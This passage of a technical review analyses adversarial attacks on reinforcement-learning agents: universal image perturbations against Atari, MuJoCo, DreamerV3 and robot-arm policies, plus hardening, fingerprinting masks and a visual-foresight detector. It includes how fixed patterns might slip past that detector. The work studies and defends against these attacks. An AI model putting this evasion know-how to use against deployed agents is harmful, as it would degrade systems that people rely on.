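The nine agents were one DQN, one A2C and one PPO agent for each of Pong, Breakout and Freeway. In Breakout, the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. In Freeway, it guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. The bound $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0 to 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, and each return is an average over ten episodes. For comparison, Tekgul and Marchal tested random noise, the original OSFW, and FGSM, which computed a new pattern for the full stack at every state.

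Random noise caused no significant drop in return. FGSM did the most damage, as expected, since it can change all four frames each time. UAP-S came second in almost every combination of game and training method. At bounds of 0.004 (about one grey level) and above, it cut the return by more than half for all nine agents. UAP-O, OSFW and OSFW(U) were roughly equal in strength, and UAP-O became effective at a bound of about 0.006.

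At 0.01, every attack reduced the return to almost nothing for eight of the nine agents. The exception was PPO on Freeway, where OSFW(U) changed as few as 20–30% of the actions in some episodes and the return stayed high. For the DQN agents on Pong and Freeway, the average returns at this bound were:

| Attack | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| FGSM | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| OSFW | −20.0 | 2.0 |
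| UAP-S | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 4.0 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | 0.5 |

A fall from 21 to about −20 is far too large to be chance, even over ten episodes. The ranking of the attacks is less certain, because each combination involved only one trained agent, and Huang and colleagues had already found that some agents were much more fragile than others. For instance, OSFW(U) beat the more elaborate UAP-S on Freeway in this table.

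The networks also use a 2015 design. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested a re-implementation of the universal attack on DreamerV3, a newer agent with a recurrent memory. The attack could change each pixel by up to 24 grey levels, but it lowered the Pong return only from 21 to 18.

### How much time the attacker has

A new frame arrives every 0.0167 seconds. The DQN agent for Pong needs a small part of this to choose and carry out an action, which leaves the attacker 0.0163 seconds per frame. Tekgul and Marchal measured these times for the DQN agent on Pong, using a workstation with one graphics card:

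| Attack | Preparation before play | Computation during play |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 0.0013 s for each state |
| OSFW | none | 5.3 s in each episode |
| UAP-S | 36 s | 0.000027 s for each addition |
| UAP-O | 138 s | 0.000027 s for each addition |
| OSFW(U) | 5.3 s | 0.000027 s for each addition |

Adding a finished pattern takes about one six-hundredth of the available time. Preparation times varied considerably. Against the A2C agent on Pong, for example, UAP-S took 11 seconds and UAP-O took 55. Even two minutes of preparation matters little, because the attacker prepares each pattern only once and can use it in any number of games. According to Schott and colleagues, universal attacks in general take tens to thousands of forward and backward passes through the network to prepare, and none during play.

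OSFW is too slow to run in real time because the attacker has to compute the perturbation while the agent is playing. Tekgul and Marchal reported in their conference slides that the attacker misses 102 states on average before the perturbation is ready. At 15 decisions a second, that is almost seven seconds of undisturbed play in every episode.

FGSM, by contrast, needs less than a tenth of the available time. If every gradient step takes about as long as the first, an attacker could fit about twelve steps between two frames. Tekgul and Marchal's argument that FGSM is unrealistic therefore depends on its need to rewrite stored frames. An attacker could avoid this by perturbing only the newest frame, as Hussenot and colleagues did in their FGSM baseline. The Atari comparison didn't include this variant, so it doesn't show that fixed patterns beat every per-state attack that is fast enough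 and works without changing stored frames.

### Simulated robots

Tekgul and Marchal also attacked PPO agents on two tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agent controls a two-legged walker in Walker2d and a human-like body in Humanoid. Each action is a list of real numbers, such as the forces at the joints, so the attacker has no small set of action values to manipulate and instead looks for a fixed pattern that lowers the critic's estimate $V(s)$. Each state in these tasks contains a single observation, so UAP-S and UAP-O are the same attack.

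Over 50 episodes per setting, FGSM was the strongest attack on Humanoid, while UAP-S overtook it on Walker2d at bounds of 0.12 and above. The attacks needed a bound of about 0.2 to be highly effective. This is 20 times the Atari bound, but the two aren't comparable because the inputs here are physical measurements, not pixels. Tekgul and Marchal conclude that universal attacks carry over to continuous control. They also note a weakness in their method, which is that a state the critic scores lower doesn't necessarily lead the actor to a worse action. They suggest attacking the actor's output directly, which may work at smaller bounds.

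### Agents hardened by training

A defender can try to train the agent to withstand perturbations. Early attempts mixed attacked states into the training data, with poor results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that one such attempt raised the return under attack on Pong from −21 to only −5. They proposed a training method based on a model they call the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP).

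In this model, the attacker may replace the true state $s$ with any state from an allowed set $B(s)$, for example all images within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The agent acts on the replacement, but the game continues from $s$. Zhang and colleagues proved that the attacker's damage has an upper limit:

$$\max_{s}\big\{V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big\} \;\le\; \alpha \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\, \pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big).$$

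Here $V_\pi(s)$ is the value of a state without an attacker and $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ its value under the strongest possible attacker. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how much the action probabilities differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The constant is

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max |R|,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount and $R$ the reward for a single step.

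The limit is very loose. With a typical discount of 0.99 and Pong's rewards of at most 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802. No two values in such a game can differ by more than 200, so the theorem guarantees something only if the distance stays below about 0.01 in every state. In practice, the theorem is useful as a guide to training, where the goal is action probabilities that hardly change anywhere in $B(s)$. A DQN agent always takes its top action, so its training adds a penalty for states in which an allowed perturbation could lift another action above it.

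To compute the penalty, the trainer has to estimate the effect of the worst perturbation in $B(s)$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for that perturbation in several small gradient steps, returning to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it, but it may miss the worst case. Convex relaxation calculates an upper bound that holds for every perturbation in the set, so it can overestimate the effect but not underestimate it.

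Tekgul and Marchal downloaded the SA-MDP agents that Zhang's group had released and attacked them with universal patterns. The training bound of these agents was only 1/255, or 0.0039, and larger training bounds had led to poor play. The hardened agents take a single frame as their state, so UAP-S and UAP-O again coincide. The average returns over ten episodes were:

| Agent and attack | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 |
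|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, ordinary DQN, UAP-S | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 | −20.6 |
| Pong, hardened DQN, UAP-S/UAP-O | 21.0 | 21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 |
| Freeway, ordinary DQN, UAP-S | 34.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Freeway, hardened DQN, UAP-S/UAP-O | 30.0 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 21.1 |

On Pong, hardening protected the agent completely at two and a half times the training bound but not at all at five times. On Freeway, the hardened agent made four fewer crossings in every clean game, but it lost its skill more slowly as the bound increased. At a bound of 0.05, all the attacks left it with about 21 crossings. These similar scores suggest that the agent fell back on some simple behaviour, perhaps walking straight ahead, which scores reasonably well in this game. If so, 21 crossings overstates how much of the trained policy survived.

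On the hardened Pong agent at 0.02, the fixed patterns did more damage than FGSM. The return was −20.6 under UAP-S and −21.0 under OSFW(U), but −14.6 under FGSM, with large variation between episodes. The agents failed because a perturbation of this size was too large for them, whether or not it was fixed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, attacked the released SA-MDP agents with PGD, using ten gradient steps for each state. At 5/255 (about 0.02), the Pong agent trained with convex relaxation fell to −19.6 and the one trained with PGD to −21.0. Tekgul and Marchal's retest probably used the convex-relaxation agents, at least for Freeway, where the clean return of 30.0 matches that version.

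Li and colleagues also tested three other hardened versions of DQN, all with a training bound of 1/255. One was their own method, CAR-DQN, which trains on the largest error that an allowed perturbation can cause, where ordinary training reduces the average error. Under the same PGD attack, the returns on Pong were:

| Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 |
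| SA-MDP | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.6 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| CAR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

The hardened agents in this table all used convex relaxation. Other agents with the same small training bound as the SA-MDP agent kept winning at 5/255, so the bound can't be the whole reason for its collapse. But a different per-state attack of the same size cut RADIAL-DQN's return to 4.9, so the choice of attack matters. Pong is also an easy case. On RoadRunner, a more complex game, CAR-DQN's return fell from about 49,000 to under 16,000 at 5/255.

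Li and colleagues included only per-state attacks, but part of their evidence also applies to universal ones, because a proof that covers every perturbation within a bound also covers the fixed patterns within it. On Pong, with a bound of 1/255, convex relaxation certified for 98.6% of CAR-DQN's frames and all of the SA-MDP agent's frames that no perturbation could change the chosen action.

Beyond the certified bound, surviving a per-state attack guarantees surviving a universal one only if the per-state attack is the strongest possible, and the attacks in these tests may not be. The hardened Pong agent, for example, did better under FGSM than under a fixed pattern of the same size. There is also evidence that robust training leaves some weaknesses in place. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which Korkmaz found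 that agents trained by the SA-MDP and RADIAL methods remained vulnerable to perturbations along directions that do not depend on the particular policy. Given its results, CAR-DQN would probably withstand UAP-S on Pong at 0.02, but this still needs to be tested directly.

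## Why one perturbation works in many states, and where it fails

A fixed pattern can ruin a whole game only if states that look different share a weakness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such shared weaknesses in image classifiers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2022) tested Atari agents by computing a pattern from a single state and applying it to all the others. This test is stricter than the universal attacks described above, which fit their patterns to many recorded states.

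### A direction taken from one state

Korkmaz trained agents for six games with double DQN, a version of DQN that corrects for overestimated action values. In one random state, Korkmaz searched for the smallest perturbation that made the agent choose a worse action, kept only its direction $v$, scaled it to a fixed length $\kappa$ and added it to every state $s_i$ of a different episode:

$$s_i^* = s_i + \kappa\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert_2}.$$

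The length $\kappa$ was small enough that random noise of the same length had little effect. Korkmaz calls $v$ a high-sensitivity direction if it sharply lowers the return and such noise does not. The impact of a perturbation is the share of the possible loss that the agent suffers:

$$\text{Impact} = \frac{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{worst}}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{worst}}$ is the return from taking the worst action in every state, so an impact of 1 means total failure. The averages over ten episodes were:

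| Perturbation | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Elastic net, new direction in every state | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Elastic net, one state of the same game | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Elastic net, one state of another game | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
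| Carlini–Wagner, one state of the same game | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

With the elastic-net search, which favours perturbations that change few pixels, a direction computed from one state and reused in every state did more damage in four of the six games than a new direction for each state. The difference was largest on JamesBond, where the new directions pushed the agent towards a different wrong action each time, while the single direction kept pushing it towards action 12, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. On CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed decisions went to one action, and the agent got stuck where almost any other action would have freed it.

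The Carlini–Wagner search, which minimises only the overall length of the perturbation, gave less consistent results. On BankHeist and JamesBond, its single direction did about as little damage as noise. A weakness in one state therefore doesn't always carry over to others.

Korkmaz uses a linear model to show how a shared direction can arise. Suppose that the agent gives each action $a$ the score $\langle w_a, s\rangle$, with fixed weights $w_a$, and takes the action with the highest score. Adding $\varepsilon w_b$ to the state changes the scores to

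$$\langle w_a, s + \varepsilon w_b\rangle = \langle w_a, s\rangle + \varepsilon \langle w_a, w_b\rangle.$$

The added term does not depend on $s$. If the weights of different actions are not too similar, so that $\langle w_a, w_b\rangle < \alpha \lVert w_b\rVert^2$ for some $\alpha < 1$, then action $b$ gains at least $\varepsilon(1-\alpha)\lVert w_b\rVert^2$ over every other action in every state. Once this gain exceeds the largest gap between $b$ and the best action, the agent always takes $b$, and it loses if $b$ is often a bad choice. Random noise of the same length has far less effect, as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. A real network's weights on the pixels vary from state to state, and how well a fixed pattern works depends on how much they vary.

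### Other games and hardened agents

Directions from one game also worked in others. In half of the games, a direction from another game did about as much damage as one from the game itself, or more. Korkmaz concludes that Atari games share "non-robust features", patterns that help an agent choose actions but that tiny changes can alter. But the agents also had similar networks and the same training method, so the effect may come partly from the way DQN agents process images. Korkmaz reports consistent results for other variants of DQN, but these don't show how much each explanation contributes.

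Korkmaz then computed directions on ordinary agents and applied them to agents hardened with the SA-MDP method. A direction computed in the same game had an impact of 1.00 on the hardened agent in Pong, 0.76 in BankHeist and 0.40 in RoadRunner, while noise had an impact of at most 0.06. A direction computed in CrazyClimber had an impact of 0.66 on the hardened agent in Pong and 0.55 in RoadRunner.

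These results do not necessarily contradict the retest by Tekgul and Marchal, in which a hardened Pong agent kept winning under fixed patterns of up to 0.01, because the two experiments limited the perturbation differently. Korkmaz limited its overall length, so a sparse pattern could change a few pixels by far more than the 1/255 for which the SA-MDP agents had trained. Korkmaz's experiment therefore shows that hardened agents are still vulnerable in some of the same directions as ordinary ones, but not that hardening fails against perturbations within its training bound.

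Hardening an agent may also change which perturbations it is vulnerable to. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) found that the smallest effective perturbations for adversarially trained Atari agents lie more in the low frequencies than those for normally trained agents, meaning that they vary more gradually across the image.

### Masks that recognise a copied agent

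Agents trained separately for the same game don't have exactly the same weaknesses, so a mask made for one may not push another into the same wrong actions. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) uses these differences to identify stolen agents. The owner of an agent computes masks that fool it, and a judge adds them to the states of a suspect agent for 40 decision steps in each of ten games. The judge then measures action agreement, the share of masked states in which the suspect and the original choose the same action.

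For this test, a mask must fool the original agent without affecting independently trained agents in the same way. The owner therefore looks for a mask $r$, bounded by 0.05 (about 13 grey levels on the 0-to-1 scale), that maximises

$$L\big(\pi_V(s+r), \hat a_V\big) - L\big(\pi_i(s+r), \hat a_i\big),$$

where $\pi_V$ is the original agent, $\pi_i$ an independent one, and $\hat a_V$ and $\hat a_i$ are their choices in the clean state. The loss $L$ is high when the mask makes an agent's clean choice unlikely. The owner averages the second term over five independent agents and applies it only where they would have made the same clean choice as the original.

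Tekgul and Asokan tested A2C, DQN and PPO agents on Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. Exact copies chose the same action as the original in nearly all masked states. Independent agents did so in less than half on average, and the majority vote over ten masks never identified one as a copy. With four actions available, two agents acting at random would match 25% of the time.

Masks that work on only one agent therefore exist, but Tekgul and Asokan selected them for this property. They also computed masks without the second term, to check whether a dishonest owner could claim someone else's agent, and these results tell us more about ordinary masks. At the same bound, the average agreement with independent agents on Pong was 0.56 for PPO, 0.32 for A2C and 0.01 for DQN. On Ms. Pac-Man it was at most 0.26. Separately trained PPO agents for Pong thus react similarly to the same mask, while DQN agents hardly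 do.

Two agents can make different mistakes and both lose, so agreement between them does not measure harm. These results are therefore compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that perturbations computed on one agent lower the scores of others. Using such a mask to control another agent's actions would be harder than lowering its score, as Hussenot and colleagues expected.

Tekgul and Asokan also compared their FLARE masks with patterns made by the DeepFool-based method behind UAP-S. They trained copies of the agents for another 200 episodes, then tested whether each copy acted like its original in masked states that had fooled the original. For DQN on Pong, counting only states where the two would have acted alike without a mask, they agreed in 92% of cases under FLARE's masks but only 12% under the DeepFool-based ones. DeepFool stops at the nearest decision boundary, which further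 training can easily shift. FLARE uses the full perturbation bound and tends to push all states towards the same action.

The DeepFool-based method found no effective pattern against the DQN agent for Ms. Pac-Man at a bound of 0.05, five times the bound that had ruined the Pong agents' play. The Ms. Pac-Man agent had no recurrent memory or special training, so a fixed pattern can fail even against an ordinary agent.

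Hardening also weakened the existing masks. After adversarial training with the RADIAL method, a stolen Pong agent kept its full score but chose the same action as the original in only 4% of masked states. But when the owner hardened the agent first and then computed new masks, copies that a thief had hardened again still chose the same action as the owner's agent in 84–89% of masked states. The hardened agent no longer responded to the old masks as it had before, but it was still vulnerable to new masks at this bound.

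### DreamerV3 and its 32 directions

At each decision step, DreamerV3 receives one 64-by-64-pixel colour image (12,288 numbers), whereas a standard DQN agent receives a stack of frames. DreamerV3 uses the image to update a recurrent memory, a list of numbers carried from one decision step to the next. The actor and critic base their outputs on this memory. In 2026, Wang and colleagues attacked DreamerV3 agents trained for Pong, for a simulated walker and for Crafter, a survival game that rewards achievements.

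They first examined which perturbations lower the critic's estimate of future reward. On 600 frames of undisturbed play, they computed a separate perturbation for each frame and stacked the results into a matrix with 600 rows and 12,288 columns. A singular value decomposition then breaks this matrix down into perpendicular patterns, ordered by how much of the data each explains. If $\sigma_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$, the first 32 patterns satisfied

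$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{32}\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{600}\sigma_k^2} > 0.95.$$

Each perturbation was therefore close to a weighted sum of the same 32 patterns. This is substantial, because the first 32 patterns in a set of 600 random perturbations would explain only about 8% of the variance. It is less surprising than the figure of 12,288 dimensions suggests, though, since 600 perturbations can span at most 600 directions.

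Wang and colleagues explain the low number by noting that the gradient reaches the pixels through a memory with far fewer dimensions than the image. This explanation also requires the network to respond to pixels in much the same way from frame to frame, which is plausible within one stretch of play.

The result supports universal perturbations because the frames share their sensitive directions. It also shows a limit, because there are dozens of these directions and a fixed pattern is only one combination of them. Wang and colleagues' attack, CIVA, adjusts the weights of the 32 patterns at every frame to lower the critic's estimate, and smooths the weights over time.

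They compared CIVA with a fixed universal pattern and four attacks that compute a new perturbation for each frame. Two of these, MAD and DAPGD, shift the action probabilities as far as possible. PA-AD trains a second agent to choose perturbations, and Illusory penalises frames that look implausible. All could change each pixel by up to 24 grey levels out of 255 (0.094 on the 0-to-1 scale), about nine times the 0.01 that ruined the DQN agent on Pong. The average returns were:

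| Attack | Walker | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | 21 | 10.1 |
| MAD | 935 | 7 | 8.1 |
| PA-AD | 787 | 17 | 8.1 |
| Illusory | 795 | 16 | 8.1 |
| DAPGD | 773 | 19 | 9.1 |
| Fixed universal pattern | 731 | 18 | 7.1 |
| CIVA | 704 | 3 | 7.1 |

On Pong, Wang and colleagues report that the fixed pattern reduces the agent's return by 14.29% and CIVA reduces it by 85.71%. These percentages treat zero as the lowest possible return, although Pong returns go down to −21. On Korkmaz's scale, with −21 as the worst return, the impacts are 0.07 and 0.43. Even under CIVA, the agent scored more points than its opponent.

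### Does memory protect the agent?

The walker and Crafter results don't support the conclusion that recurrent memory protects an agent from fixed patterns, though the Pong result alone might suggest it. On the walker, the fixed pattern was the second strongest attack, causing a drop of 23.25% compared with 26.07% for CIVA. On Crafter, the two attacks tied.

The Pong figures are also weak evidence. Each average covers five episodes by a single trained agent, and Wang and colleagues give no measure of variation. The average of five whole-number scores is usually not a whole number, but all six returns under attack on Pong are. Either the five games under each attack ended almost identically, or the figures come from single games. The attacks also began at step 200, so the returns include points the agent won before then.

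The fixed pattern was a re-implementation by researchers proposing a rival attack. UAP-S and UAP-O aim to change the chosen action in critical states, whereas the re-implementation looks for the pattern that most increases the average difference between clean and attacked action probabilities, measured, for example, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That can produce large changes in probability without changing many actions, or change actions where it hardly matters. With this measure, the procedure as printed can't start, because it begins with a blank pattern, where the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the code that produced the results must have been different. A better-designed fixed pattern might have done more damage on Pong.

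Wang and colleagues argue that a recurrent memory dilutes perturbations that change rapidly from frame to frame. If so, a constant pattern should work well against an agent with such a memory, as it did on the walker and in Crafter. But one of their own tests is evidence against this explanation. When they switched off CIVA's smoothing on the walker, the perturbation changed almost three times as much between frames, yet return fell slightly more, by 26.84% instead of 26.07%. The choice of patterns mattered much more. Return fell by only 6.90% when they used 32 random patterns instead of the computed ones.

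Evidence from other agents also suggests that memory alone offers little protection. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) reports tests of PPO agents with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a common kind of recurrent network. Under the strongest attack, the return of an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot fell from 5,696 to −513. Only agents that also had robust training withstood the attacks better. The tested agents received physical measurements instead of images, and the attacks adapted to each state, so the results do not directly apply to fixed patterns on a screen.

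### Fixed patterns on different robot policies

The 2025 study *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* comes closer to a direct test, because it compares fixed image patterns on policies with and without memory. The policies control a simulated robot arm and are trained on demonstrations, a method called behaviour cloning. Plain behaviour cloning predicts an action from the current input, and LSTM-GMM adds a recurrent memory and a more flexible representation of possible actions. Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) samples many candidate actions and picks the one a network scores highest. Diffusion policy refines random noise into a sequence of actions, and VQ-BET uses a transformer to predict actions in coded form.

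The attacker knew each policy's weights and computed a pattern with a bound of 16/256, or 0.0625 on the 0-to-1 scale. In the Lift task, the robot picks up a cube, and in the Can task it moves a drinks can into a bin. The success rates were:

| Policy | Lift, clean | Lift, noise | Lift, attacked | Can, clean | Can, noise | Can, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
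| LSTM-GMM | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| IBC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Diffusion policy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| VQ-BET | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

(The success rate of 0.97 for diffusion policy on Lift, mentioned in the first section, came from a pattern computed on a separately trained copy.)

LSTM-GMM failed about as badly as plain behaviour cloning, despite its recurrent memory. On Lift, some of the failure may come from a general sensitivity to disturbance, because random noise alone cut its success rate to 41%. But on Can, it succeeded in 83% of trials under noise and only 5% under attack. Recurrent memory is therefore not enough to stop a fixed pattern, although these policies learned from demonstrations rather than rewards.

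Other features of a policy seem to matter. IBC kept most of its success rate on Lift, possibly because it chooses among many sampled actions. Its results on Can don't show whether it resists the attack, because it almost always failed there even without one. The comparison also shares a weakness with the DreamerV3 tests, because the attack maximises each policy's own training loss. A high success rate under attack may show that the policy is robust, or only that raising this loss is a poor way to make it fail.

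Patterns also transferred between types of policy, but unevenly. On the Can task, a pattern computed on diffusion policy cut the success rate of plain behaviour cloning to 1% and that of LSTM-GMM to 11%. VQ-BET still succeeded half the time under that pattern, and 91% of the time under one computed on plain behaviour cloning. On the Lift task, few patterns transferred. The five policies each use a ResNet-18 image encoder, which may explain some of the transfer, but the experiments did not test this by varying the encoder.

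## Detection by predicting or reconstructing the observation

An Atari game follows fixed rules, so each new frame depends almost entirely on the frames before it and the agent's last actions. A detector can therefore predict the next frame and compare it with the frame that arrives. Comparing the two pixel by pixel would be difficult, because the predictor's own errors can easily hide a perturbation of one or two grey levels. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, instead compared the agent's responses to the two frames.

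### How visual foresight works

The detector needs a second network, $G$, which predicts the current observation from the last $m$ observations and actions:

$$\hat o_t = G(o_{t-m}, \dots, o_{t-1},\; a_{t-m}, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

The policy then runs twice, once on the received frame $o_t$ and once on the predicted frame $\hat o_t$. The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of action probabilities and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold $H$:

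$$D_t = \sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid o_t) - \pi(a \mid \hat o_t)\big| > H.$$

The formula omits the older frames in the stack. The distance $D_t$ runs from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 2, when they don't overlap.

Suppose an agent can move up, move down or stay, and its probabilities for these actions are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 on the predicted frame. On a clean frame, they might be 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, a distance of 0.10 from the prediction. If an attacker perturbs the frame and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, the distance rises to 1.30. Any threshold between these two distances separates the clean frame from the perturbed one.

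After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame. In the example, it moves up, as it would have done without the attack.

The method needs no adversarial examples for training. Lin and colleagues trained the predictor for each game on a million frames, about 18 hours of play at 15 decisions a second. The agent that produced these frames chose a random action 30% of the time, so they also included the consequences of moves a good player would avoid.

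### The original results

The 2017 experiments used DQN agents playing Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method (FGSM repeated in small steps) and the Carlini–Wagner attack, all bounded at 0.003 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about three quarters of a grey level. All three compute a new perturbation for each input. The attacker knew the policy's weights but did not know that a detector was running.

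Each decision step had a 50% chance of being attacked. Lin and colleagues reported precision–recall curves, which show precision at every level of recall, rather than error rates at a single detection threshold. Visual foresight compared favourably with three detectors designed for single images. One of these was an autoencoder with the same architecture as the predictor, but it reconstructed the current frame and didn't use the agent's actions. Its weaker results suggest that the past frames and actions, and not just the size of the network, helped visual foresight detect attacks.

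The curves are hard to apply elsewhere, partly because real attacks may occur on far fewer than half of all steps. They also include only attacks that changed the agent's action. Lin and colleagues left out failed attempts because they thought including them might make performance look unreasonably high. For this detector, including them may instead make performance look lower, since a perturbation that leaves the action unchanged will usually produce a smaller distance $D_t$ and so be harder to detect.

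In another test, the attacker perturbed 200 frames in a row, about 13 seconds of play, then paused and started again. The distance closely tracked the attacked periods. When the agent acted on the predicted frame after each alarm, it kept much of its score even when the attacker perturbed a large share of the steps. Choosing a random action after an alarm worked much less well, so the predicted frame accounted for much of the benefit.

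Lin and colleagues repeated the test on Pong with predictors saved at six points during training, and the more accurate predictors detected attacks better. They therefore expected the method to work better in games and controlled indoor robotics, where the next image is predictable, than in open environments.

### The 2022 retest

Tekgul and Marchal rebuilt visual foresight for their own DQN agents on Pong and Freeway, predicting each frame from the previous three. They chose an alarm threshold of 0.01 because it gave the best detection and recovery. The average returns of the defended agents over ten episodes were:

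| Game and bound (0-to-1 scale) | No attack | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 0.01 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −21.0 |
| Pong, 0.02 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.7 | 9.4 | 5.3 | −20.5 |
| Pong, 0.05 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −20.0 | 7.6 | −14.1 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, 0.01 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 24.1 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 20.9 |
| Freeway, 0.02 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 1.1 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 4.4 |
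| Freeway, 0.05 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 |

The FGSM column confirms the original finding, even at bounds up to 17 times larger. The defence was much less reliable against universal perturbations. On Pong, it made no difference under OSFW(U) and only partly restored the score under UAP-S and UAP-O. On Freeway, the agent still made at least 20 crossings under every attack at a bound of 0.01, but at 0.05 it made none under OSFW(U).

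In clean games of Freeway, the defended agent made 32 crossings instead of 34. False alarms probably account for the difference, because each one replaces the agent's normal choice with one based on an imperfect prediction. The retest measured returns and lost games, not alarms, so it doesn't show how often false alarms occurred.

Tekgul and Marchal describe visual foresight as effective against UAP-S because it can recover the agent's average return, but their table shows a weaker result. At a bound of 0.01, the defended Pong agent averaged 0.7 under UAP-S, far below the maximum of 21. This is close to its average of 0.4 under UAP-O, against which they call the defence not very effective. They may have been referring to the number of lost games. At this bound, the undefended agent lost all ten games under each attack, while the defended agent lost none under UAP-S and two under UAP-O. However,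 ten wins would give an average margin of at least 1, so the 0.7 must come from different games or include unfinished ones.

Under UAP-S, the defended agents did worst at the smallest bound in both games, probably because a stronger perturbation shifts the action values further and so triggers the alarm more often, after which the agent acts on the predicted frame. On Pong at a bound of 0.02, the agent with visual foresight still outscored its opponent on average under UAP-S and UAP-O, while the hardened SA-MDP agent collapsed.

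### Why a fixed pattern can get past the predictor

Tekgul and Marchal note that the defence depends on the predictor's accuracy and on the threshold. That alone doesn't explain why it worked so well against FGSM and so poorly against OSFW(U). The more likely cause is that a universal perturbation is also present in the past frames the predictor uses, but this is an inference, and they didn't test it.

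Most of an Atari screen stays the same from one frame to the next, so a predictor learns to copy whatever does not move. It may also copy a faint pattern that appears in every past frame, as if the pattern were part of the background. In the invented example, the predicted frame might then give probabilities of 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10, against 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 for the received frame. The distance would be 0.10, as in a clean game, so the detector would not raise an alarm, and the agent would still move down even if it did.

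The frame stack probably makes this worse. Tekgul and Marchal describe the state used for the comparison as partially predicted, which suggests that it contains three received frames and one predicted frame. Suppose that the attacker adds the same pattern $v$ to every frame and that a remnant $u$ of it survives in the prediction. Let $w_1$ to $w_4$ show, as in the derivation of UAP-O, how strongly the pixels of each frame favour a rival action. Under a linear approximation, the attack shifts the balance towards the rival by these amounts:

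$$\text{received state: } (w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4)\cdot v, \qquad \text{comparison state: } (w_1+w_2+w_3)\cdot v + w_4\cdot u.$$

The detector responds only to the difference, $w_4\cdot(v-u)$. If all four frames contribute equally and the predictor removes the pattern completely ($u = 0$), the detector measures a quarter of the shift. The other three quarters remain in the state the agent uses to choose its replacement action.

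The results partly fit this explanation. FGSM was the only attack in the retest that computed a new pattern for every state, and the only one from which the agents fully recovered. With FGSM, the past frames either stay clean or carry patterns that change from step to step, which a predictor is less likely to copy. But the explanation doesn't account for the large gap between UAP-S and OSFW(U), since both put a pattern on every frame. The UAP-S pattern is fainter overall, which may affect how much of it survives in the prediction. Giving the predictor clean past frames while the policy receives perturbed ones would test the explanation directly.

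Lin and colleagues considered perturbed past frames in 2017. They expected these frames to do little harm, because an attacker designs the perturbation to fool the policy and not the predictor. That may be true of the predicted picture as a whole, but a picture that looks plausible can still contain a faint pattern to which the policy reacts. Lin and colleagues also argued that an attacker who wanted to mislead the predictor would have to start earlier and perturb more frames, which would make the attack easier to notice. A universal perturbation is on every frame anyway, so this requires nothing extra of the attacker.

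### Detecting and denoising in simulated robots

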